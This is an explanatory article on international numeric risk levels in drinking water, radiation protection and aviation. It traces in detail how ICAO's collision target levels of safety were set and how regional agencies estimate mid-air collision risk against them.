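# Internationally agreed numeric risk levels in aviation, radiation protection and drinking water

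## What an agreed numeric risk level is and who sets one

An agreed numeric risk level is a figure, set in advance and shared between countries, for how much of a particular danger people will accept. Three fields have used such figures for decades. To decide how far apart aircraft must fly, aviation planners estimate the rate of fatal mid-air collisions and compare it with a target level of safety (TLS), expressed in fatal accidents per flight hour. Radiation protection limits yearly doses to 1 millisievert (mSv) for a member of the public and an average of 20 mSv for a worker. For many cancer-causing chemicals in drinking water, the recommended concentration is based on an added lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000.

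These figures come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) and the World Health Organization (WHO). They take effect through national governments, which may adopt, tighten, loosen or ignore them. The three bodies cannot themselves fine an airline, a reactor operator or a waterworks.

### Reading a risk number

A risk number means little without a probability, a harm and a unit of exposure. In WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022), the probability is 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000), the harm is an additional case of cancer, and the exposure is a lifetime of 70 years drinking water that contains the chemical at the recommended concentration. A town of 100,000 people who drank this water could expect at most one extra case in 70 years, on top of the many thousands from other causes. A country of 50 million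 could expect at most 500 extra cases over the same period, or about seven a year.

WHO presents the figure as an upper bound that allows for large uncertainties, and warns against reading it as a prediction of how many cancers will occur. The true risk is very probably lower and may be close to zero.

Risk levels use different units of exposure, which are easy to overlook. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as very low. Over 70 years, that risk adds up to about seven in 100,000, so WHO's lifetime level of one in 100,000 is about seven times stricter, even though HSE's number is ten times smaller. WHO's level also includes cancers that patients survive, whereas HSE's covers only deaths. A rate per flight hour measures risk per unit of activity rather than per person. If airlines double their flying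 and the collision rate stays the same, the expected number of collisions doubles.

Harms as different as diarrhoea and cancer can be compared only with a common measure. WHO uses the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. WHO's ceiling for waterborne disease is a millionth of a DALY per person per year, or about 32 seconds of healthy life. It considers this roughly equivalent to a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100,000.

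The millisievert (mSv) is the unit of effective dose, a weighted measure of radiation to the whole body. A dose is not itself a probability, but it serves as an approximate indicator of cancer risk. Natural sources give the average person in Britain about 2.3 mSv a year, according to the *Statement on low dose* (2025) by COMARE, the committee that advises the British government on radiation and health. The limits apply to doses received in addition to this natural radiation.

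### The linear no-threshold assumption

No study could detect one extra cancer among 100,000 people over 70 years. The evidence comes from much higher exposures, so someone has to decide how to extrapolate from it to low ones. Radiation protection uses the linear no-threshold assumption, under which any dose above zero adds to the risk of cancer and, at low doses, the added risk is proportional to the dose. For example, 1 mSv adds a hundredth of the risk that 100 mSv adds. ICRPaedia's *Linear-non-threshold model* (2019), an entry in ICRP's online glossary, applies the same assumption to heritable disease. Scientists dispute how accurate the assumption is at the lowest doses. *Essentials of the System of Radiological Protection* (2025) defends it as a prudent basis for policy that acknowledges the uncertainty "without ignoring potential harm".

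Many of the drinking water numbers are based on much the same idea. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, WHO assumes a theoretical risk at every level of exposure and usually extrapolates in a straight line from animals on very high doses to people on very low ones. Toxicologists believe that most other poisons do no harm below some dose, so for these assessors usually start with the highest dose at which an experiment found no adverse effect. They normally divide it by 100, which combines a factor of ten for the difference between animals and humans with another factor of ten for the differences among humans.

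If a hazard has a safe dose, scientists can look for it and set the limit below it. But if the risk falls in a straight line to zero, every dose above zero carries some risk. Setting a limit then means deciding how much risk is tolerable, which scientists cannot determine from toxicology.

### What happens when a number is exceeded

Most of these figures are not limits, though people often call them all "limits". The quickest way to tell them apart is by what happens when one is exceeded.

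A dose limit caps the total dose that a person may receive from all regulated sources in planned situations, such as the normal running of a power station. An operator who lets someone exceed it has broken the law. ICRP recommends a figure, but the national regulator sets the legal limit, according to the passages collected in ICRPaedia's *Quotes from Publications on the System of Radiological Protection*. According to the same passages, the limit does not apply to patients, whose doses are part of their treatment, or to informed volunteers doing urgent rescue work.

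After an accident a strict cap makes little sense, since the contamination is already there and nobody planned it. For emergencies, and for existing exposures such as radon in homes, ICRP uses a reference level: a dose that guides the authorities in deciding whom to protect first and how far to go. A family living above the reference level has not broken any rule. ICRP kept this division between limits and reference levels in *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection*. (WHO also writes of a "reference level of risk", but means by it the tolerable burden of disease, which is something else.)

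The collision figure in aviation is a target. Analysts estimate collision risk by feeding traffic data and reported deviations into a model. If the estimate for a stretch of airspace is above the target, flights continue while the authorities look for the errors that raised the estimate and try to remove them.

A guideline value, WHO's term for a recommended concentration in drinking water, has no legal force until a country writes it into its own standards. For chemicals that damage DNA, WHO advises that moderate short-term exposure above the value does not significantly affect the risk, because the calculation assumes a lifetime of drinking. WHO marks some values as provisional, either because the health data are too uncertain or because treatment plants cannot achieve the health-based concentration or laboratories cannot measure it. In the second case, the published value is higher than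 the health-based one.

Staying under the number is seldom enough. Radiation protection also requires keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account, even below the limit, which ICRP calls optimization. WHO likewise asks suppliers not to let good water deteriorate to the guideline value.

### Tolerable and acceptable, one person and many

The clearest vocabulary for discussing these risk levels comes from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from such stations was tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could debate them. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992. HSE distinguishes accepting a risk, which means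 taking it more or less as it stands, from tolerating one, which means living with it for some benefit on the understanding that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further where they can.

HSE later extended the scheme to other industries. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and "broadly acceptable" regions. The upper limit of the tolerable region is a yearly risk of death of about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. For both groups, a yearly risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. HSE estimates that this is about the chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home, and ten times the chance of being killed by lightning.

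HSE acknowledges that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in construction was about one in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. HSE sometimes acts even when a risk is low. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year in Britain, which put the risk in the broadly acceptable region. HSE still pursued landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because the deaths fell on tenants who had little say in the matter.

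Other fields use the words more loosely. In aviation, each state sets its own "acceptable level of safety performance". WHO comes closer to the British usage. It uses "tolerable" daily intake for contaminants, which serve no purpose in the water, and keeps "acceptable" for substances that have a purpose, such as food additives. ICRP's system contains both parts of HSE's idea. According to *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Homma, Le Guen and colleagues, 2026), the dose limits determine what is tolerable, and optimization what is reasonable.

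All the HSE figures so far describe individual risk, the chance that a particular person comes to harm. Individual risk is meaningful only for the people exposed, because, as HSE points out, the average Briton's risk of dying while hang-gliding is of no use to a hang-glider. Societal risk is the chance of one event that harms many people at once, with the resulting disruption and loss of trust. HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this criterion on ministers' judgment that the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, after improvements, was just tolerable.

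The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that 10,000 people live beside a chemical plant, and that each year there is a one in 5,000 chance of an accident that kills 50 of them. Each resident's own risk of being killed is then one in a million a year, which is at the edge of what HSE calls broadly acceptable, but the risk from the plant as a whole is at the limit of what HSE would tolerate. Dose limits and guideline values concern the risk to individuals, while the collision target is expressed in accidents, each of which could kill hundreds, so it is closer to a measure of societal risk.

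### ICAO, ICRP and WHO

ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, works under a treaty called the Chicago Convention. All 193 member states sit in its Assembly, but a Council of 36 of them adopts international standards and publishes them in annexes to the Convention. ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices in 19 annexes, and a new standard or practice typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. A state can depart from a standard, but Article 38 of the Convention then requires it to notify ICAO immediately of the difference. Article 38 does not require notice of differences from recommended practices, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*.

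ICRP is a charity registered in England and Wales, not an intergovernmental body. An international congress of radiologists created it in 1928, and it now has a small secretariat in Ottawa and about 350 experts from some 40 countries. ICRP's *Governance* describes its recommendations as a mixture of science and value judgements, and leaves the writing of regulations to national authorities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization, bases its safety standards heavily on ICRP's recommendations, and the European Union has written them into directives. Legislation in most countries also follows them closely, so a dose limit in national law usually began as an ICRP recommendation.

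WHO, the United Nations agency for health, has issued guidance on drinking water for more than 60 years but deliberately does not set international standards. Its main reason is that each country does better to weigh risks against benefits for itself, and each country makes the final decision on whether a given value is worth its cost. A government can also change the risk level behind a guideline value, multiplying the value by ten if it prefers a risk of one in 10,000 or dividing it by ten if it prefers one in a million.

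### How to examine a number

None of these figures follows from science alone, so it makes sense to ask how each was chosen, which countries adopted it in their own rules, which changed it, and what reasons they gave. A committee may have started from the accident record, the risks people already run in other jobs, or what the equipment of the day could achieve, and a written record of its reasoning may not survive.

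Nobody can directly observe a risk of one in 100,000, so inspectors measure a proxy, such as the concentration of a chemical in a water sample, the reading on a worker's dosimeter, or the number of times aircraft strayed 300 feet or more from their assigned altitude. The last questions are how accurately the proxy reflects the risk and who has to act when it is too high.

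## Aircraft separation: how the collision target was chosen

Aviation's collision target goes back to a dispute in the 1960s over how far apart jets should fly across the North Atlantic. Radar on land could not reach the middle of the ocean, so controllers assigned each flight a track and an altitude and relied on the crew to keep to them. Neighbouring tracks at the same altitude were 120 nautical miles (222 km) apart. A 1964 proposal would have reduced the spacing to 90 nautical miles, making room for more aircraft on the routes that airlines wanted.

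In January 1966 ICAO agreed to a spacing of 90 miles above 29,000 feet, where jets fly most economically. In March the international pilots' federation decided to tell its 27,000 members to refuse the narrower spacing, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Pilots May Delay Atlantic Flights* (1966). Pilots offered 90 miles were to wait for a 120-mile track or fly below 29,000 feet, where a jet burned so much fuel that it might have to refuel at Gander, Newfoundland. The British government told Parliament that jets could still get 120 miles on request at those lower levels (Hansard, 1966). By August the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had restored 120 miles at all altitudes, citing the complexity of running two standards and the work that requests for altitude changes made for controllers. Aviation Week's *Business Commercial Aviation News August 1966* nevertheless presented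 the decision as a vindication of the American pilots' union.

Neither side could prove its case, because nobody knew how accurately crews navigated in mid-ocean or how much risk would be too much. ICAO gave the question to its North Atlantic Systems Planning Group, which was set up in 1965 and made up of the states that controlled traffic over the ocean. The group compared radar positions on both sides of the Atlantic with flight plans, and the United States stationed ships with radar under the main routes, according to ICAO's *History* of its European office. To calculate the collision risk from these measurements, the group used a mathematical model named after P. G. Reich, who had published the theory at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment in 1964.

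### How the Reich model works

The model treats each aircraft as a box with the length, width and height of a typical airliner. Two boxes collide only if they overlap along the track, sideways and vertically at the same time, so controllers need to plan a gap in only one of these dimensions. For two jets at the same altitude on parallel tracks, they plan a sideways gap.

Analysts start with how often an aircraft draws level with another on the next track. They multiply this by the chance that navigation errors have closed the sideways gap, and then by the chance that the two aircraft are separated vertically by less than the height of an airliner. This last chance is large because both crews are trying to fly at the same altitude. In 1997 the North Atlantic group put it at one half. The multiplication assumes that sideways and vertical errors are independent, so the result will be wrong if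 whatever pushes an aircraft off its track also tends to push it off its altitude.

The chance of two aircraft closing the sideways gap is the hardest part to estimate, because few aircraft ever stray as far as the next track. Analysts measured how far off track aircraft were when they came back into radar range, fitted a curve to these errors, and used it to estimate the chance of very large ones. The curve had one component for ordinary wandering and another for blunders. FAA's *Considerations on Collision Risk Analysis for Decision Making in the NAT Region* (1981) explains that, with a curve of this shape, the chance of sideways overlap between aircraft on widely spaced tracks is roughly twice the chance that one aircraft strays the whole distance, because either of the two may stray. So in the typical collision in the model, one aircraft is on its correct track and the other has strayed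 all the way onto it, rather than both straying and meeting halfway.

Collisions are far too rare to measure the risk by counting them, although that would be simpler. *Airborne Separation Assurance Systems* (Brooker, 2002) gives an example based on a million flight hours a year, roughly the figure for British en-route traffic. At a target of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per flight hour, Britain could expect one mid-air collision in 134 years. If 134 years passed without one, a statistician could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was less than three times the target. After a single year without a collision, the upper bound would be about 400 times the target.

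### The first target and the settlement

To judge whether a modelled collision risk was acceptable, the planning group needed a figure to compare it with, which it took from statistics of aircraft accidents. By 1966 the group was using the phrase "target level of safety", which appears in ICAO's *NAT SPG 02 1966 Report* (1966). It first suggested a range of values up to 4 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. It later settled on 2 × 10⁻⁸ for collisions due to lost sideways separation, because it expected better technology to make flying over the Atlantic safer. At traffic levels of about 1980, this meant one collision in roughly 150 years.

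With the navigation methods of the 1960s, which included radio beacons and sometimes star sightings, 120-mile spacing met the target but 90-mile spacing did not, so by this measure the pilots had been right.

The airlines instead got their extra capacity through "composite separation", which the group recommended around 1970. It kept the basic tracks 120 miles apart and added tracks midway between them, 1,000 feet higher or lower. Machol's *An Aircraft Collision Model* (1975) credits the analysis with a redesigned system that gave each side at least as much as it had originally asked for. Composite separation fits that description, since jets at the same altitude stayed 120 miles apart while the airlines had a track every 60 miles. Two decades later, Machol recounted in *Thirty Years of Modeling Midair Collisions* how analysts had gone on to apply such models to the Pacific, domestic airspace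 and landings on closely spaced runways.

### From accident records to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

Vertical separation took longer. Barometric altimeters, which measure air pressure, become less accurate as an aircraft climbs, so in 1960 aviation authorities doubled the minimum vertical gap above 29,000 feet from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. According to ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), the choice of 29,000 feet was based less on evidence than on how high the aircraft of the day could fly. As jets came to cruise above that altitude, the wider gap halved the number of levels available to them.

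Several attempts to restore the 1,000-foot gap failed, mainly because nobody had a clear method for assessing the risk. The fuel shortages of the 1970s made the question more important, and in 1980 an ICAO panel on separation concluded that the potential benefits justified a long and expensive investigation. From 1982 Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four western European countries studied the question, and in December 1988 the panel considered their results.

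Each study needed a figure for tolerable risk. Most analysts started with the worldwide accident record, projected the falling accident rate forward to about 2000, and divided the result among the causes of accidents to find the share for vertical collisions. Some also calculated how many years would pass between mid-air collisions of any kind among cruising aircraft at a given target, then adjusted the target until the interval seemed acceptable.

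The studies produced values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. The panel agreed on a value within this range, 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.5 accidents per billion flight hours. In airspace with a million flight hours a year, that is one collision in 800 years, counting each collision as two accidents. In its account, ICAO explains where the range came from but not why the panel chose this value.

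The analysts set the target by projecting the falling accident rate forward, because they assumed that flying should keep getting safer at about the same pace. They did not ask passengers what risk they would accept, or treat the current accident rate as good enough. ICAO also chose to count fatal accidents rather than deaths, on the grounds that spacing can affect how many aircraft collide but not how many people are on board.

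### How the target became an equipment requirement

The panel used 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ to decide how accurately an aircraft must hold its altitude. It ran the Reich model in reverse, fixing the risk, assuming a level of traffic, and solving for the error the aircraft may make.

The manual's example has two streams of traffic flying in opposite directions along the same route, one 1,000 feet above the other. It assumes 2.5 passings per aircraft per flight hour. The panel set this figure high to leave room for growth. The traffic it studied in European airspace had the equivalent of 0.575 passings per aircraft per flight hour, even with crossing routes included.

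Most of these passings are harmless even if a crew is at the wrong altitude, because the aircraft are slightly to one side of each other. The manual assumes that sideways errors have a standard deviation of 550 metres and that an aircraft is 45 metres wide. Its formula for the chance of sideways overlap is the width divided by the standard deviation times the square root of two:

45 ÷ (550 × 1.414) = 0.058

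Multiplying the two figures gives the rate at which an aircraft passes directly above or below another:

2.5 × 0.058 = 0.145 per flight hour

This is about once in seven hours of flying. On each of those occasions only the planned 1,000 feet of altitude prevents a collision. The remaining question is how often the 1,000 feet may turn out not to be there. Dividing the target by 0.145 gives a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 59 million, and the check in the other direction is:

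0.145 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour

The full model includes one more factor, for aircraft that start to overlap vertically or sideways while they are already passing. Two 45-metre aircraft meeting head-on at a closing speed of 1,740 km/h pass in about a fifth of a second, during which one drifts vertically by about a metre relative to the other, so the factor is only 1.04. When one aircraft slowly overtakes another, the pass lasts nearly nine seconds and the factor is 2.73, so ICAO counts each overtaking as about 2.6 head-on passings.

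Since a collision destroys two aircraft, ICAO counts it as two accidents. The example already allows for this, because analysts double the number of passings in a stretch of airspace before dividing by the flight hours. If aircraft fly 1,000 hours and pass each other 1,250 times, the passing frequency is 2.5 per flight hour. Doubling the final answer again would overstate the risk by a factor of two.

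The panel translated the target into limits on height errors across the whole fleet, because an engineer cannot test an altimeter against a probability of one in 59 million. Fewer than two errors in 1,000 may exceed 300 feet, and fewer than 3.5 in a million may exceed 500 feet. The strictest limit allows fewer than 1.7 errors in 100 million to be between 950 and 1,050 feet, which would put an aircraft at its neighbour's level. Technical bodies turned these limits into airworthiness standards. To fly with the 1,000-foot gap, an aircraft needs two independent altitude measurement systems, an automatic device for holding altitude, and an alarm that warns the crew when the aircraft strays from its altitude. An aircraft with an altimetry error of 245 feet or more does not comply.

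By the same arithmetic, more accurate sideways navigation increases the risk of a vertical collision, a result ICAO calls paradoxical. If satellite navigation halves the standard deviation to 275 metres, the chance of sideways overlap doubles to 0.116, because aircraft that keep closer to the centre of a route are more likely to fly directly over one another. To stay within the target, either the number of passings must then fall by half or aircraft must hold their altitude better than the standard requires. ICAO allows planners to trade traffic against navigation accuracy in this way, but it never allows the probability of losing the vertical gap to rise above 1.7 × 10⁻⁸.

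### Why the North Atlantic added a second target

The figure of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ covers only technical risk, which is the risk of collisions that happen because altimeters and autopilots do not hold the assigned altitude accurately enough. It excludes collisions caused by controllers clearing flights to the wrong level, pilots mishearing instructions, turbulence, emergency descents, or sudden climbs in response to a collision warning. For these causes, ICAO told regional authorities in the first edition of the manual only to make sure that the risk did not grow when they halved the vertical separation.

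The North Atlantic became the first region to introduce the reduced vertical separation minimum (RVSM), on 27 March 1997. The planning group decided from its records that operational errors deserved at least as much attention as technical ones. It therefore kept the target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for technical risk and added an overall target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for loss of vertical separation from any cause, which allowed as much risk from human error and emergencies as from equipment. ICAO leaves the overall target to regional agreement, but regions around the world have used the same figure.

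In June 1997, ICAO's *Summary of Discussions and Conclusions of the Thirty-Third Meeting* (1997) gave the first estimates for the altitudes where the new spacing applied. Technical risk was 0.12 × 10⁻⁹, about a twentieth of its target. Large height deviations, in which aircraft were 300 feet or more from their assigned altitude, contributed 6.41 × 10⁻⁹. The total of 6.53 × 10⁻⁹ was above the overall target, and equipment accounted for only 2% of it. The region would have passed by a wide margin if it had kept only the technical target, which did not cover large height deviations.

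The larger number was uncertain because much of it came from a single error. In July 1996, eight months before the new spacing began, an aircraft flew at the wrong level around 35,000 feet for an unknown length of time. The analysts assumed 55 minutes, roughly the time until the next routine position report would have revealed the mistake. No such errors were reported in the first two months of the new spacing, but the analysts assumed that they would continue at the old rate. They still expected the estimate to fall below the target by August, once the 1996 error dropped out of the 12-month average. The group had already begun to require an extra radio call whenever a crew reached a new level, so that mistakes would be discovered sooner.

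Whether the estimated risk was acceptable also depended on which target the group applied. For 1996, when the 2,000-foot vertical separation was still in force, the group estimated the vertical risk at 8.05 × 10⁻⁹. That was well within the older target of 2 × 10⁻⁸, which still applied, but above the new one.

### Dividing up the risk

By the 1990s, ICAO's figure for mid-air collisions in cruising flight, from all causes and in all directions, was 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour. Brooker describes how analysts assigned a third of this, 5 × 10⁻⁹, to the vertical dimension, then split that third between the loss of planned separation and other errors. An equal split gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ for each.

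These fractions are convenient, but they seem unlikely to have come from accident data. Collisions do not divide equally among three dimensions, and on the North Atlantic in 1997 the split between equipment and other causes was closer to 2 to 98 than 50 to 50. Brooker argues that a comparatively large part of the allowance should go to cases in which an aircraft accurately follows the wrong flight path, because these will dominate if responsibility for separation passes from controllers to pilots.

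If planners give one cause of collisions too small a share of the total risk, they have to demand wider spacing or better equipment to control a cause that contributes little to that total. Brooker (2004), in *Radar Inaccuracies and Mid-Air Collision Risk*, criticises the target for aircraft that controllers separate by radar on these grounds, calling it "over-cautious". He calculates that the target would be 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ if planners budgeted the risk consistently.

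Brooker does not want to abolish the target, however. He describes it as a design hurdle, and thinks that most of the practical difficulty lies in estimating the risk actually achieved. The target also has to be divided somehow, since a manufacturer must design an altimeter before anyone knows how many mistakes controllers will make. Fixed shares let each group work to its own figure, and the total is met if every group meets its share. The boundaries between shares can also change. In 2025 a meeting of North Atlantic states adopted a combined estimate of vertical and lateral collision risk, according to ICAO (2025), which should make the line between those two shares matter less.

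An earlier dispute provides the best argument for leaving an imperfect number alone. In the 1970s the North Atlantic group wanted to halve the spacing between tracks to 60 miles, and in 1976 ICAO adopted a navigation standard to make this safe. The standard required aircraft to spend less than 0.053% of their flying time 30 miles or more off track, and less than 0.013% between 50 and 70 miles off, close to the neighbouring track. Monitoring from 1978 did not show that aircraft met the second condition. Crews were entering wrong positions into their navigation systems, and misunderstandings with controllers were more common than expected. Some members of the group then proposed giving less weight to such errors, since many were dangerous only near one point on the route. The new analysis usually produced a lower estimate of the risk.

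The United States objected. FAA staff and their co-authors from Princeton University pointed out that the new analysis had not changed how any aircraft flew. They accepted that the Reich model did not measure the true risk exactly and probably overstated it. But the group had used that model and that target together to judge 120 miles safe and 90 miles unsafe, so the target was meaningful only with that model. Adopting a more lenient model while keeping the old target would mean accepting more real risk without having decided to. Averaging the risk over the distance between two reporting points would also allow low risk in one place to mask high risk in another. The 60-mile spacing took effect on 30 October 1980, and the group's members were still arguing about the weights when they met in Paris the following spring.

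## Aircraft separation: the yearly check and the regions above the target

Where aircraft fly 1,000 feet apart vertically, monitoring agencies check each year whether the risk of collision is below the target. Measuring that risk by counting collisions would take centuries, so the agencies estimate it from errors that could have led to one. Over the North Atlantic, the estimate for vertical separation has exceeded the target every year since 2022, but aircraft there still fly 1,000 feet apart.

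### How the agencies estimate the risk

ICAO's regional planning groups set up the agencies, five of which monitor vertical separation in Asia and the Pacific. ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), the record of a regional safety meeting in Bangkok, describes the data they collect. Each state sends its agency a sample of its December traffic, from which analysts estimate how often aircraft pass one another. The agencies also collect measurements of how accurately aircraft hold their altitude and monthly reports of large height deviations. A model of the kind used to set the target uses these data to estimate collision risk in two parts, technical and operational.

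A faulty altimeter misleads both the crew and the controller, so to assess the technical risk, the agencies have to measure each aircraft's true height independently, using ground stations, GPS units or the position signals that aircraft broadcast. Operators must have a sample of each fleet measured every two years or 1,000 flight hours. Between 2016 and 2026, the agencies for North America and the Pacific identified 278 aircraft with large altimeter errors and were still evaluating 27 of them.

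Operational risk comes from human mistakes, bad weather and emergencies, and the agencies know about these only if somebody reports them. In Asia and the Pacific, the most common large height deviation starts when one control centre hands an aircraft to the next without passing on a change of altitude. The model uses the time the aircraft spent at a level where no controller was keeping others away from it, and the number of levels it crossed on the way. If the receiving controller notices the mistake before the aircraft arrives, the duration is zero and the report adds nothing to the estimated risk. In 2025 controllers reported 86 deviations at the transfer point between Incheon in South Korea and Shanghai, but they had caught every one in time, so the estimated operational risk there was zero.

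On the North Atlantic, a scrutiny group reviews each report and decides whether the event created any risk. A working group of mathematicians then calculates the estimates.

### The latest estimates

The figures below come from ICAO's *NAT Annual Safety Reports* (2024 and 2025), which cover the North Atlantic (NAT). The estimates are in billionths (10⁻⁹) of a fatal accident per flight hour, and the target is 5 for each dimension.

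| North Atlantic | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight hours (millions) | 1.15 | 1.90 | 2.11 | 2.25 | 2.39 |
| Vertical estimate | 2.9 | 8.8 | 20.3 | 33.1 | 22.0 |
| Lateral estimate | 1.0 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 4.9 |
| Minutes at an unprotected altitude, per million minutes flown | 0.62 | 0.88 | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.36 |

Multiplying a rate by the yearly flight hours turns it into something easier to picture. For 2025:

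5 × 10⁻⁹ × 2.39 million ≈ 0.012 fatal accidents a year, or one in about 83 years

22.0 × 10⁻⁹ × 2.39 million ≈ 0.053 fatal accidents a year, or one in about 19 years

ICAO counts a collision as two accidents, so the target rate is equivalent to one collision about every 167 years, and the 2025 estimate to one about every 38 years.

The North Atlantic had no accidents in any of the five years, but that is weak evidence of safety. Even if the estimates for 2023 to 2025 were right, the chance of no vertical collision in those three years would have been about 92%, compared with about 98% if the risk had been at the target.

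A few long errors account for much of the total. ICAO attributes 44% of the 2025 vertical estimate to two events, without which it would have been 12.4. In 2024 the longest deviation lasted 71 minutes. Another, in Norwegian-controlled airspace for which ICAO had no traffic data, raised that year's estimate from 33.1 to 39.0. Without the four longest deviations, the 2024 estimate would have been 17.3. Because the estimate depends so heavily on a few events, luck may explain much of a fall of a third from one year to the next.

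The other regions are closer to the target or below it. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) gives a vertical risk estimate of 5.67 for the Pacific area and 1.55 for the Asia area. Technical risk accounts for 0.22 of the 5.67 in the Pacific and 0.84 of the 1.55 in Asia, where operational risk accounts for the other 0.71.

Much of the difference between the two areas arises because mistakes last longer in the Pacific area. In 2025, the average large height deviation lasted 28 seconds in the Asia area and 2.6 minutes in the Pacific area, where much of the traffic is far from land and radar.

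The Pacific figure of 5.67, just above the target, is also an average of two very different kinds of airspace with almost equal flight hours. The estimate was 8.05 over the ocean and 3.21 in the airspace that Japan controls, so the average does not represent either one well.

Low estimates also deserve some suspicion, because the model leaves out errors that nobody reports. In 2025 there was one report of a vertical or horizontal deviation for every 2,100 flight hours in South Korean airspace, compared with one for every 46,000 in South-East Asia. According to ICAO, the agency for South-East Asia told the Bangkok meeting that months without any reports from places such as Delhi and Hanoi might mean that controllers were not reporting everything.

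### What happens above the target

An agency can analyse and report the errors, but only states can act on its findings. In Asia and the Pacific, a regional group also keeps a list of hot spots, places where reports cluster. A cluster goes on the list if it produces enough reports, contributes enough risk, or exceeds the target on its own. To come off the list, it must stay below all three thresholds for two consecutive years, and the states must show that their remedies have worked.

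Gaps in communication and surveillance at the boundary between the airspace controlled from Mumbai and from Muscat in Oman led to 138 reported deviations in 2023. India has since extended its surveillance with satellites that pick up aircraft position signals, and the number of reports fell to 132 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. The operational risk fell proportionally much more, from 2.79 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.04 × 10⁻⁹. Better surveillance would reduce the risk more than the number of reports, because it helps controllers correct mistakes quickly even when it does not prevent them. ICAO has kept the boundary on the list because 52 reports is still too many. A new control system, which Mumbai was due to complete at the end of 2026, would allow the two centres to exchange flight data automatically.

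Similarly, controllers handling traffic between Hawaii and the American mainland reported 42 deviations in 2025, two more than in 2024, but the total time at the wrong altitude halved and the vertical estimate fell from 15.1 to 6.4. A software tool now alerts them to conflicts caused by incorrect handover information, but they have to start each check manually.

Other fixes have stalled. Nine of the 13 hot spots have been on the list since 2015, including the transfer point between Incheon and Shanghai. South Korea finished its equipment for automatic data exchange in June 2023 and asked to begin trials, but China cited technical constraints. When South Korea pressed in Bangkok for more active discussion, the chair replied that the group monitors hot spots and tracks remedies, and that the states would have to work out the details between themselves.

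Exceeding the target brings no penalty and does not automatically return the spacing to 2,000 feet. Controllers may suspend the 1,000-foot spacing during severe turbulence, but that is a response to the day's weather. States can withdraw an aircraft's approval to fly in this airspace if it does not hold its altitude accurately. In 2023, the Asia-Pacific guidance stopped listing large height deviations as grounds for withdrawal. Withdrawal therefore covers altimetry errors, where the risk is already well within its target, but not the handover mistakes that cause most of the risk over the oceans.

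ICAO's regional planning group also keeps a public list of states with safety deficiencies. In 2026 the Bangkok meeting recommended listing Afghanistan, which had sent no data since August 2021; Myanmar, which had sent no deviation reports for 2025; and India, which had 48% of its fleet's required height checks outstanding. All the deficiencies it proposed concerned missing reports or overdue height checks, and none was for exceeding the target.

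### Africa before the change

An unmet target can have more influence before the spacing changes. African states planned to introduce the 1,000-foot gap in September 2006, and their monitoring agency commissioned a risk assessment from the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. In *Pre Implementation Collision Risk Assessment for RVSM in the Africa Indian Ocean*, Moek and Smeltink (2005) estimated the technical risk at 1.35 × 10⁻⁹, well within its target of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. They estimated the total risk at 65.2 × 10⁻⁹, about 13 times the target for total risk, and concluded that the states had to reduce the number of incidents substantially to meet that target.

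A second model of the same incidents gave an estimate of 342.6 × 10⁻⁹. Most of the difference from the first estimate came from three aircraft that had levelled off at the wrong altitude, in the path of oncoming traffic. They contributed about 26 × 10⁻⁹ in the first model and 265 × 10⁻⁹ in the second. Both estimates were far above the target.

Moek and Smeltink deliberately left the collision warning systems that aircraft carry out of their risk estimate. These systems can prevent an accident after every other safeguard has failed. On 10 July 2026 an Airbus and a Boeing flew towards each other at 36,000 feet off the Canary Islands until their warning systems sounded, and one descended while the other climbed, according to *TCAS-Alarm über dem Atlantik* (2026), a report by the German news site aero.de. Leaving out such systems makes an estimate too high. However, the two analysts also thought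 it very likely that African controllers and crews were not reporting every incident, which would make the estimate too low. They warned that better reporting would at first raise it further.

African states introduced the 1,000-foot gap in September 2008, two years later than planned. Delaying such a change is easier than reversing it. Once airlines have built their schedules around the extra cruising levels, going back would leave them with seven levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet instead of 13.

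### Has the target lost its force?

Risk over the North Atlantic, the busiest oceanic airspace in the world, has been above the target in four years. ICAO still maintains that safety there "meets or exceeds global expectations", even in years when the region misses the target. The same report calls the target a globally established benchmark, so it is unclear what those expectations are.

Similarly, ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026), a briefing by the chair of the region's safety oversight group, lists a review of the calculation method as the response to the excessive vertical estimate. The group also planned to "Evaluate TLS realism for current operations", meaning it would consider whether the target level of safety (TLS) is realistic.

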